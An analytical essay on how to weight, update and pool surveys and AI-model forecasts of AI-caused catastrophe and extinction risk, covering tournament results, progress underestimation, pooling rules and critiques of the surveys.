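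Considering only slow and rapid progress exaggerates the effect of news that points to moderate progress. Suppose the risk by 2050 is 1% under slow progress, 2% under moderate progress and 5% under rapid progress. Moving 30 percentage points of probability from slow to moderate progress raises the total risk by 0.3 points, while moving them from slow to rapid progress raises it by 1.2 points.

Medians also don't combine as the formula requires. Take three experts:

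| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.64% |
| Second | 10% | 1% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Third | 20% | 2% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Median of each column | 20% | 1% | 5% | 1.4% |

Putting the three medians into the formula gives 1.8%, but the median total is 1.4%. To revise the estimate properly, we would need to reweight each person's answers before taking the median.

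The panel's answers without any assumption about progress allow a rough check. To reproduce them with two scenarios, r would have to be 24% for the estimate to 2030, 25% for 2050 and 38% for 2100. But r should be the same for all three estimates, because they refer to the same scenarios for 2030. Leaving out the middle scenario and using medians could both contribute to the difference.

Reweighting also assumes that the news changes only the scenario probabilities. Philosophers call this method Jeffrey conditionalization, and it fails when the same news affects the risk within a scenario. Suppose AI progress is faster than expected because researchers found a way to make models more reliable. That discovery raises the chance of rapid progress, but it may also lower the 5% estimate. If progress was faster because companies cut back on safety testing, the estimate should rise. The conditional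 estimates therefore also go out of date, though more slowly if most of the news concerns speed.

The choice of forecasters matters more than any of these details. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold. This meant that *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, would grow as much in two years before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, their medians were close, at 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

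The superforecasters and experts disagreed about what would follow from an acceleration. The survey covered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, while the experts' were above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so a large gap remained. Even if the question of speed is settled, totals can therefore differ by a factor of 40, depending on whose conditional estimates go into the formula. The exact figures are uncertain because there were 18 participants, who sometimes disagreed by orders of magnitude.

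### How earlier forecasts of AI progress fared

If old forecasts of AI progress were wrong in a consistent direction, a reader can correct the scenario probabilities behind old risk estimates. The 2022 Persuasion Tournament is the best test of this, because the same people forecast both progress and risk. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

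| AI result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

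Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models contributed to all four, so the evidence is probably closer in strength to that from a single question, where the ratio was between 2 and 4 to 1.

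Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may simply expect more progress than generalists do, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

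Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

The institute then compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so weighting the tournament's risk estimates by track record would add little. Skill may still matter in judging extinction risk, because 38 questions, many about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, are a weak test of skill.

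More recent forecasts missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
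| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about the two test scores than most of his fellow panelists. He finds that superforecasters and the public predicted the slowest progress, followed by AI experts, and that company leaders predicted slightly too much. The mathematics forecast comes from the 2024 Expert Survey, so at least some of that survey's results are now out.

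He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he had assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also thought of benchmark scores as rising by equal amounts, when a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts can go out of date while a survey is still open. On 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute opened the eighth wave of its panel, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

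Some forecasts, however, were accurate or predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though the result on a cybersecurity test was 20 points above the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 Expert Survey in 2023 and judged the researchers' overall forecast "just right". The underestimation is therefore clearest for forecasts made since 2022, and it varies a lot with who made them.

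### From underestimated progress to underestimated risk

Forecasters in 2022 expected AI to advance more slowly than it has. This implies that they also underestimated the risk only if faster progress means more risk. The panel's forecasters, both optimists and pessimists, largely agreed that it does, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how often a disaster would reach the threshold of 10% of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to bring protective laws first.

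Their agreement doesn't establish that speed causes the risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an election. The economy may be more likely to do badly after an opposition victory because a bad economy helped the opposition win. Similarly, rapid AI progress may be most likely in a world where companies race and governments stand aside, and the racing, rather than the speed, could make that world dangerous. Rapid progress would then still be a reason to revise an estimate, because it is also evidence of a race, but it wouldn't show how much a slowdown would reduce the risk.

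There is only weak evidence that the low estimates also depended on an expectation of slow progress. The superforecasters in METR's pilot kept low estimates even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention. McCaslin and colleagues measured how much forecasters expected to learn from each question, as a percentage of the most they could learn. For their eight superforecasters, a question about AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response scored 6.34%, while one about machines reaching parity with human intelligence scored 0.14%. The measure also depends on how likely they thought each event was, so the low score doesn't prove that parity wouldn't change their estimates. Experts were more interested in whether AI would be well aligned, meaning that it would reliably do what its designers intend.

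The panel's ratios indicate how large the correction could be. If a superforecaster was certain of slow progress in 2022 and is now certain of rapid progress, the panel's factor of 5 would raise the tournament's 0.38% for AI extinction to 1.9%, still below the AI experts' original 3%. This is an extreme case, since probably nobody in the tournament was so certain, and the factor comes from other people's estimates of a less severe event. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments, which also suggests that the groups disagree about more than the pace of AI.

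If human-level AI arrives early, that matters less for questions that already assume such AI exists, such as the Expert Survey's question about its long-run impact. A respondent who expected human-level AI in 2060 should change their answer only if an earlier arrival makes a bad outcome more likely.

The risk must also not have fallen for other reasons. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, so AI can improve faster than expected without changing the world faster than expected. Governments have also begun to act. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Someone who assumed in 2022 that governments would do nothing should find this mildly reassuring, unless they think the government acted because the models were more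 dangerous than expected.

The correction should apply only to estimates made before the surprise. A panel member who answered in May 2026 had already seen most of the benchmark results, so raising that answer because of them would count them twice. A better reason to adjust newer estimates is that forecasters seem to keep underestimating AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. If the panel's probability of rapid progress is too low for the same reason, a reader should raise r in the formula and leave the 1% and 5% unchanged. Faster progress therefore supports raising most estimates from 2022 somewhat, but only those that depended on slow progress should rise by a large factor.

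### Asking AI models every week

Another way to keep an estimate current is to ask the question again after every important event, but human experts would soon tire of this. On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from four AI models every week. It uses the models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale, and takes at most one from each family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the unweighted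 median of the four answers.

| Event, as forecast on 10 September 2026 | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity, with AI as the proximate cause | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe of that size from any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The models' forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Their median was 6%, three times the human experts' figure for a similar question. The human panel's medians implied a nearly constant hazard, while the models' medians imply a hazard of 0.01% in the first year, about 0.14% a year from then until the end of 2030, 0.29% a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% a year after that.

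The Outlook also estimates how the risk depends on AI capabilities. Each model forecasts the top score on the Epoch index six months ahead, then the risk if the score turns out higher or lower than its median forecast. The median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 across the ensemble. Multiplying the headline 0.47% by this factor gives about 0.67%.

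Once the score is known, anyone can compare the models' new forecasts with the ones they gave in advance for that score. This tests their consistency without waiting for a catastrophe. The test would be rough, because six months of other news will also have arrived and newer models may have replaced the original four.

That replacement creates the same problem as a changing survey sample. Suppose the four forecasts were 1.5%, 5.5%, 6.5% and 7.5%, with a median of 6%. If a new model with a forecast of 7% replaces the lowest one, the median rises to 6.75% even if there has been no news. The institute publishes each model's forecasts separately, so a reader can follow one model over time until it leaves the dashboard.

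The Outlook's forecasts are also not independent of the human surveys. The models learned from much of the same writing about AI risk, and their web searches may well find the panel's published estimates. Multiplying the models' odds by the panel's, as if they were separate evidence, would then count the panel's information twice.

### Can AI models forecast rare events?

The case for trusting the models comes from ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI model reached parity with superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, its forecasting test. Alexander adds that specialized systems now equal or beat the best humans at traditional questions, with general models about six months behind them. However, *The copier line* recounts that Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, objected to the ForecastBench comparison because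 the human scores came from one round of forecasts in July 2024. Newer models were therefore being compared with human forecasts made two years earlier.

Skill on such questions may not carry over to very small probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that among the winning bots in a forecasting competition, the practice most strongly associated with better results was capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum. When most events have a substantial chance of happening, a cap protects against mistakes that would badly hurt a bot's score. But a bot that never goes below 1% can't give a forecast of 0.47% or 0.01%. The Outlook's models go that low, but we can't tell from their scores on ordinary questions whether they should have given 0.05% instead.

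The outcome is unlikely to show which figure is right either. The Outlook's forecast implies a 99.53% chance of no catastrophe by the end of 2030, and a forecast of 0.05% implies a 99.95% chance. If no catastrophe happens, the likelihood ratio will be 1.004 in favour of the lower figure, which is almost no evidence. Many resolved questions about rare events could reveal a general tendency to forecast 0.5% when the right answer is 0.05%, but those questions would need to resemble AI catastrophe in whatever way makes the models err.

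The capability-conditional forecasts have a further weakness. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier, apparently because they didn't fully understand the task. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is experimenting with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can replay a catastrophe from a saved position as often as they like, changing one thing to see what difference it makes. That should show how well AI models separate conditional from causal questions within a game.

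## Latest survey only, a weighted pool, or no combined figure

On the actual AI-risk surveys, the half-life matters less than which groups a reader admits and which baseline a reader extremizes from.

### The repeated survey

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the easiest case because its median probability for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The pooled figure is therefore 5% whatever half-life is used to weight the surveys, and whether they are averaged in probabilities or in log-odds. Only extremizing changes this figure, raising or lowering it depending on the baseline.

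Whether AI researchers seem to have grown calmer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys depends on which question we use. For the "extremely bad" outcome, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, so the combined figure is 9% if we use only the newest survey, 11.0% if each survey's weight halves every two years, and 11.5% with equal weights. Over the same 14 months, the mean for the basic extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so the half-point rise is well within sampling error.

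The 2024 results on risk are still missing. If that year's median turned out to be 10%, a reader who uses only the newest survey would move from 5% to 10%, while one who weights all four surveys equally would move to 6.25%.

### Estimates that run to 2100

Five estimates run to 2100 or can be converted to that date. The table gives each group's median for the period 2027–2100, assuming a constant hazard, and the group's weight under a long and a short half-life.

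| Group and end of fieldwork | Event | Median | Age in years | Weight, 10-year half-life | Weight, 2-year half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | AI causes extinction | 0.36% | 4.2 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| AI experts, October 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2.8% | 4.2 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 3.7% | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
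| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 25% | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Expert panel, June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 5% | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

With the two-year half-life, for example, the weighted mean is

(0.23 × 0.36% + 0.23 × 2.8% + 0.33 × 3.7% + 0.73 × 25% + 0.81 × 5%) / 2.33 = 10.4%.

The next table shows each rule's result with all five estimates and without the summit attendees. The last two rows use an exponent of 1.5.

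| Rule | Mean, all five | Log-odds, all five | Mean, without summit | Log-odds, without summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 7.4% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Ten-year half-life | 8.0% | 4.0% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Two-year half-life | 10.4% | 6.1% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Newest only | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Equal weights, extremized from 50% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Equal weights, extremized from 1% | 18.3% | 6.6% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

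The results range from 0.3% to 18.3%. Switching from equal weights to a two-year half-life multiplies a result by at most 1.7. Leaving out one survey of 59 people can reduce a result by a factor of 2.8. Changing the baseline from 50% to 1% makes a result eight to ten times as large.

Shortening the half-life at first moves the mean of all five estimates (first column) away from the newest one, the panel's 5%. The mean rises from 7.4% to 10.4% as the half-life shrinks to two years, and reaches 12.7% at six months, because the summit's 25% also gains weight. The two surveys were only about three months apart, so the mean doesn't drop to 6.5% until the half-life is about a month.

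It's also unclear what event a pooled 7.4% refers to, since the five groups judged four different events. The figure is still useful as an upper bound, though not as an estimate, for the groups' average probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, if respondents are consistent and the conversion to 2100 is sound. Such an extinction would count as an instance of every event in the table, so no group's median for it should exceed the median listed here.

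Some of the summit's 25% covers disasters that don't involve AI. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated what share of each panelist's estimate of total catastrophic risk came from AI. The median share among experts was 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Applying these shares to the summit's figure gives 16.8% or 7.5%. People who attend a meeting on AI safety probably attribute more of the risk to AI than these experts did, so the non-AI disasters don't explain most of the gap between 25% and 5%.

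Pooling is more meaningful when the events match. The 2022 Persuasion Tournament also covered an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, for which superforecasters gave 2.13% and AI experts 12%. Ignoring the small adjustment for the years already passed, combining these with the 2026 panel's 5% gives a mean of 6.4% with equal weights and 5.8% with a two-year half-life. Averaging log-odds gives 5.1% either way. The agreement is partly luck, because the new estimate lies between the two old ones. Even when the events match, the result of extremizing depends on the baseline. The 5.1% becomes 1.2% with a baseline of 50% and 11.1% with a baseline of 1%.

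### Dates, respondents and wording

To see how much date matters, we can compare pairs of results that differ mainly in one respect.

| Main difference | Comparison | Results | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Expert Survey, "extremely bad" outcome, median, 2016 and 2023 | 5% and 5% | 1 |
| Date | Same, mean, 2022 and 2023 | 14% and 9% | 1.6 |
| Wording | Expert Survey 2023, basic question and "human inability to control" AI, median | 5% and 10% | 2.1 |
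| Respondents | Tournament 2022, AI catastrophe, superforecasters and AI experts | 2.13% and 12% | 6.3 |
| Respondents | Tournament 2022, AI extinction, same groups | 0.38% and 3% | 8.1 |
| Respondents and event | 2026 panel and 2026 summit | 5% and 25% | 6.3 |

Groups that answered in the same months differ by several times more than any change in the one long series, and people within a group differ even more. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) reports that a quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at or below 0.25%, and a quarter put it at or above 12%. The odds at these two quartiles differ by a factor of 54.

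The comparison probably understates the effect of date, because the long series stops in 2023 and researchers may have changed their minds a great deal since then. But a change in opinion would have to multiply the odds by six to match the gap between the two groups in the tournament, and no repeated survey of AI risk has found a change close to that size.

### Using only the latest good survey

The simplest policy is to find the latest good survey and quote it. It rests on four premises:

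1. Today's respondents know the evidence behind the older answers.
2. They have taken it into account correctly.
3. The latest survey covers the event and period the reader cares about.
4. Its respondents are at least as well placed to judge the risk as the earlier ones.

The first two are the familiar conditions for a newer estimate to make an older one redundant, and they are roughly plausible for public news. The last two cause more trouble in practice. Someone who had simply followed the newest published figure through 2026 would have seen this:

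| 2026 | Respondents | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| February | Summit attendees | 25% |
| March | Audience at a Harvard event, before the talk | Median in the 40–60% range |
| June | Expert panel | 5% |
| September | Four AI models in the Automated AI Risk Outlook | 12.3% |
| November | 241 language models | About 10% |

None of these jumps is evidence that anyone changed their mind. The March and November figures even come from nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted its wording from the 2023 Expert Survey, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reused it.

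The November study is an awkward case for this policy. It put the question to 241 models from 33 developers, five times each, and collected a probability, a 90% interval and a short explanation. The survey is recent and its sample is large, but an older model's knowledge may end well before the survey date, so its answer can already be out of date. Like the models in the Outlook, these models also learned from much of the same text, so their answers are far from independent.

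A defender would say that the word "good" is there to exclude such cases. That's fair if the reader fixes the criteria before looking at the results. If we require human respondents, AI as the named cause, a fixed end date, and a group that wasn't recruited for its concern about the risk, the panel's 5% qualifies and the summit's 25% doesn't. But the panel judged the risk of mass death, not extinction. For AI-caused extinction by 2100, the latest survey that meets the same criteria is the 2022 tournament. Two groups answered it in the same months and their estimates differed by a factor of eight, so we can't use dates to choose which one to quote.

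Using only the latest survey works much better within a single series. If the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about catastrophe again in 2027, with the same wording and mostly the same people, the new median should largely replace the 5%. Even then, the older answer would be worth keeping to check whether people had overreacted to recent news.

### Pooling with stated weights

People who prefer a pool point out that every survey has its own peculiarities. If the 2026 panel is unusually calm, or its questions are worded in a way that lowers answers, quoting that survey alone gives the reader the full error, while a pool dilutes it. They also assume that the estimates can be adjusted to refer to the same event and that somebody can defend the weights.

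The obvious objection to a weighted pool is its choice of weights. Even equal weights are open to dispute, because in the pool of five they count the tournament twice and give 59 summit attendees as much influence as 655 AI researchers. If each organizer gets equal weight instead, the tournament and the panel split the Forecasting Research Institute's share, and the mean rises from 7.4% to 10.5%. No outcome will show which weighting was better. The best reply is that using only the latest survey also assigns weights, one to that survey and zero to the rest, and these are no easier to justify. If a pool's weights are stated, a critic can at least change them and recalculate.

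A deeper objection is that pooling reduces only the errors that forecasters don't share. Suppose each person's log-odds contain a personal error and an error common to everyone, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. One person's total error is then typically about 2.1. The average of a thousand people still has a typical error of about 1.5, which puts the odds off by a factor of about 4.5. Pooling therefore cuts the typical error by less than a third, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the first few dozen people.

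Narayanan and Kapoor expect the shared part to grow. The tournament rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called *reciprocal scoring*, because nobody can wait until 2100 to reward them for accuracy. Now that the medians are public, forecasters in a later tournament could use them as the obvious guess about what others will say, so estimates might converge without any new evidence. A pool of old and new surveys would then count the old medians once directly and again through the forecasters who had anchored on them.

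Pooling is therefore easiest to defend when groups judged the same event separately, as in the three-part pool above, and hardest to defend when it averages whatever numbers have appeared. A pooled result should also be reported with the figures that other assumptions would give. "About 5%, or 1% to 11% depending on the baseline for extremizing" is harder to quote than "5%", but it lets readers see which assumption to dispute.

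### Objections to the survey questions

Some critics would publish no combined figure, partly because the surveys asked different questions and averaging the results doesn't answer any of them. This is a decisive reason not to treat 7.4% as "the" probability of AI catastrophe. It doesn't rule out combining answers about the same event, or using answers about different events to set an upper bound.

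Other critics object to the individual surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explains why he declined to answer the 2023 Expert Survey after reading its questions. He thought many of them took an existential-risk perspective for granted, and some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Respondents did not have to justify their answers, and he doubts that most of them analyzed the questions carefully. He would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit separately.

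Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, or what the AI could do and when. But naming loss of control as the cause raised respondents' estimates, so adding mechanisms might inflate the figures he already distrusts.

Katja Grace's main answer to the framing objection is that her survey's four questions about extinction-like outcomes produced similar medians. Half of the respondents had also answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned even as an example. This is good evidence that no single phrase produced the 5%. It's weaker evidence against Dietterich's view, because respondents to all four questions could give a number for a disaster without having to justify it.

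Another concern is who took part in the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation, as she usually does with requests from strangers, and suspects that people who reply are more junior or more eager to be heard. Others pointed to the survey's funding from effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to existential risk.

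Grace's replies in the AI Impacts FAQ are fairly detailed:

- About 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. They can see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.
- If the 5% who dropped out had all been the least worried respondents, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the later extinction question, both medians would still be 5%.
- Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety specialists can't make up much of the sample.
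- People who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" also had a median of 5%.
- Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, and they gave higher risk estimates.
- In 2022 she tried different combinations of logos and affiliations on the invitations and saw no systematic effect on response rates.

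The fourth point is the strongest. If worried people had been overrepresented in the survey, removing those with a serious interest in the subject should have lowered the median. On funding, Grace adds that much of the money went to paying respondents, which would make little sense for a team that wanted a biased sample.

None of this shows what the other 85% think. Half of the respondents gave at least 5%, and they make up 7.5% of the people who received invitations. In principle, the share of all invited researchers who would give at least 5% could be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%. Nobody believes either extreme, but the evidence against them is indirect. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Twelve did so, out of tens of thousands, and two of them listed possible harm from such research among their reasons.

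### Objections to the probabilities themselves

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject the use of any such probability in public policy. They have no objection to forecasts of existential risk as academic work or as a help to private decision-makers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and a bare probability isn't one.
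2. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, with a reliable theory, or with a record of good judgment.
3. AI-caused extinction has no relevant past cases, and no theory of it comes close to the physics of asteroid impacts.
4. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at judging very small probabilities.
5. Aggregation can't supply the missing basis, because forecasters may share the same biases.

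The asteroid comparison clarifies the third premise. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur. They can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The proposed comparisons for AI, such as the extinction of other species or the industrial revolution, provide little evidence about whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

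For the fourth premise, they imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Assuming true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they calculate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have a better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that such overestimation is undetectable.

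That conclusion is too strong. Their calculation assumes the two people forecast different events, so luck outweighs a tiny difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. If all the events have true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. A research group could run a test of that size, but it would still have to persuade a sceptic that skill at forecasting a thousand assorted rare events carries over to AI extinction, so a weaker form of the premise still holds.

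Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the figures are probably too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under logarithmic scoring, forecasters receive an infinite penalty if they give zero probability to something that then happens, so cautious forecasters lean upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons for *underestimation* on the grounds that those who call for restrictions bear the burden of proof, but a reader who wants to know the risk has to consider those reasons too.

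In the comments on their essay, Aryeh Englander asked how, if the probabilities are so unreliable, the two can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. He accepted their advice to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates, provided the range includes high ones. Grace argues in her FAQ that every policy on AI relies on some guess about the future, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She also concedes that the forecasts are rough, and that a worrying figure should usually lead to closer analysis instead of action based on the exact number.

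Another commenter noticed a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. A policymaker needs to know how much an intervention would change the risk. We can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody does anything, but there is no such baseline for AI, because without human activity there would be no AI, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of building a product. A respondent's 5% already includes some guess about how hard people will try to prevent the disaster, so two respondents could agree about the technology and still give different figures because one expects a stronger response from governments.

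Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, applies this scepticism to pooling and updating. She writes that combining expert predictions turns many baseless numbers into one, and that "a fresher hunch is still just a hunch". She is right if the individual answers contain no information, in which case no method of weighting them will help. But to support her claim that experts guess no better than anyone else, she cites a passage about experts' poor accuracy from the report on the 2023 survey. The same passage goes on to say that averages of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate, and that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make such guesses.

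The claim that the figures are *completely* uninformative doesn't fit well with how people produce them. Forecasters on the 2026 panel gave reasons that others can examine, such as the time governments need to adapt, and their estimates varied with the scenario in a sensible direction. The estimates could still be badly wrong in absolute terms. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they say that nobody should restrict other people's freedom based on a median alone.

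### A dated series for each population

A fourth practice is to publish the results side by side, with a separate dated series for each group and question, and leave them uncombined. For AI-related risk, it would currently look like this:

| Population | Event | Medians so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% (2016), 5% (2022), 5% (2023), 2024 unpublished |
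| AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% (2022), 5% (2023) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% (October 2022) |
| AI experts in the tournament | Same | 12% (October 2022) |
| Expert panel | Same | 5% (June 2026) |
| Four AI models | Same | 12.3% (September 2026), then weekly |

In the table, only the AI researchers have more than one dated answer from human respondents, and their latest is three years old. The practice should become more useful as organizers repeat their questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do with its panel.

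Separate series also avoid assuming that one group is always more worried than another. In the tournament, superforecasters gave much lower risks of extinction than AI experts did. But on the 2026 panel, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. A correction that raised superforecasters' answers to match experts' on extinction would widen the gap on smaller disasters.

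A decision often doesn't need one number, contrary to the usual complaint about reporting no combined figure. Suppose a safety measure is worthwhile whenever the chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity is above 1%. All four groups who judged that event put its chance higher, so pooling their estimates can't affect the decision. If the measure is worthwhile only above 4%, the superforecasters disagree with the other groups about whether the risk is high enough, and a planner should examine that disagreement. Averaging would let the choice of weights determine the decision without anyone having decided whom to believe. Some readers will still average the columns themselves, and organizers can't stop them.

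### What a combined figure has to disclose

People quickly drop details when they repeat these numbers. Shendruk quotes the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who in September 2026 put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade". A few lines later she describes this as more than 10% by 2030. At a constant hazard, 10% over ten years corresponds to 4.4% by the end of 2030. Her table of well-known people's estimates, from above 0% for Sam Altman to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, omits when each estimate was made and when the period it covers ends, so readers can't weight the estimates by age or convert them to a common period.

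Anyone who publishes a combined figure should state at least six things. For the 3.6% obtained by averaging the log-odds of all five groups, they would be:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Fieldwork dates | June–October 2022, October 2023, February 2026, 19 May–10 June 2026 |
| Event | Four different events; the result is only a ceiling for AI-caused extinction |
| End date | 2100, with the researchers' answers converted from 2123 at a constant hazard |
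| Respondents | 88 superforecasters, AI experts from a group of 59 specialists, 655 AI researchers, 59 summit attendees, and the expert panel |
| Weights | Equal for each group's median, with no extremizing |
| Sensitivity | 2.1% without the summit; 6.1% with a two-year half-life; 7.4% as a mean of probabilities; 0.7% or 6.6% if extremized from 50% or 1% |

The sensitivity row matters most, because analysts make some choices before anyone chooses a weight. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts turn the Expert Survey's answers about timing into a single curve. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so an analyst has to fit a complete distribution to each person's answers and then aggregate the distributions. Both steps involve judgment calls, so a published date for human-level AI depends partly on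 the analyst's choices.

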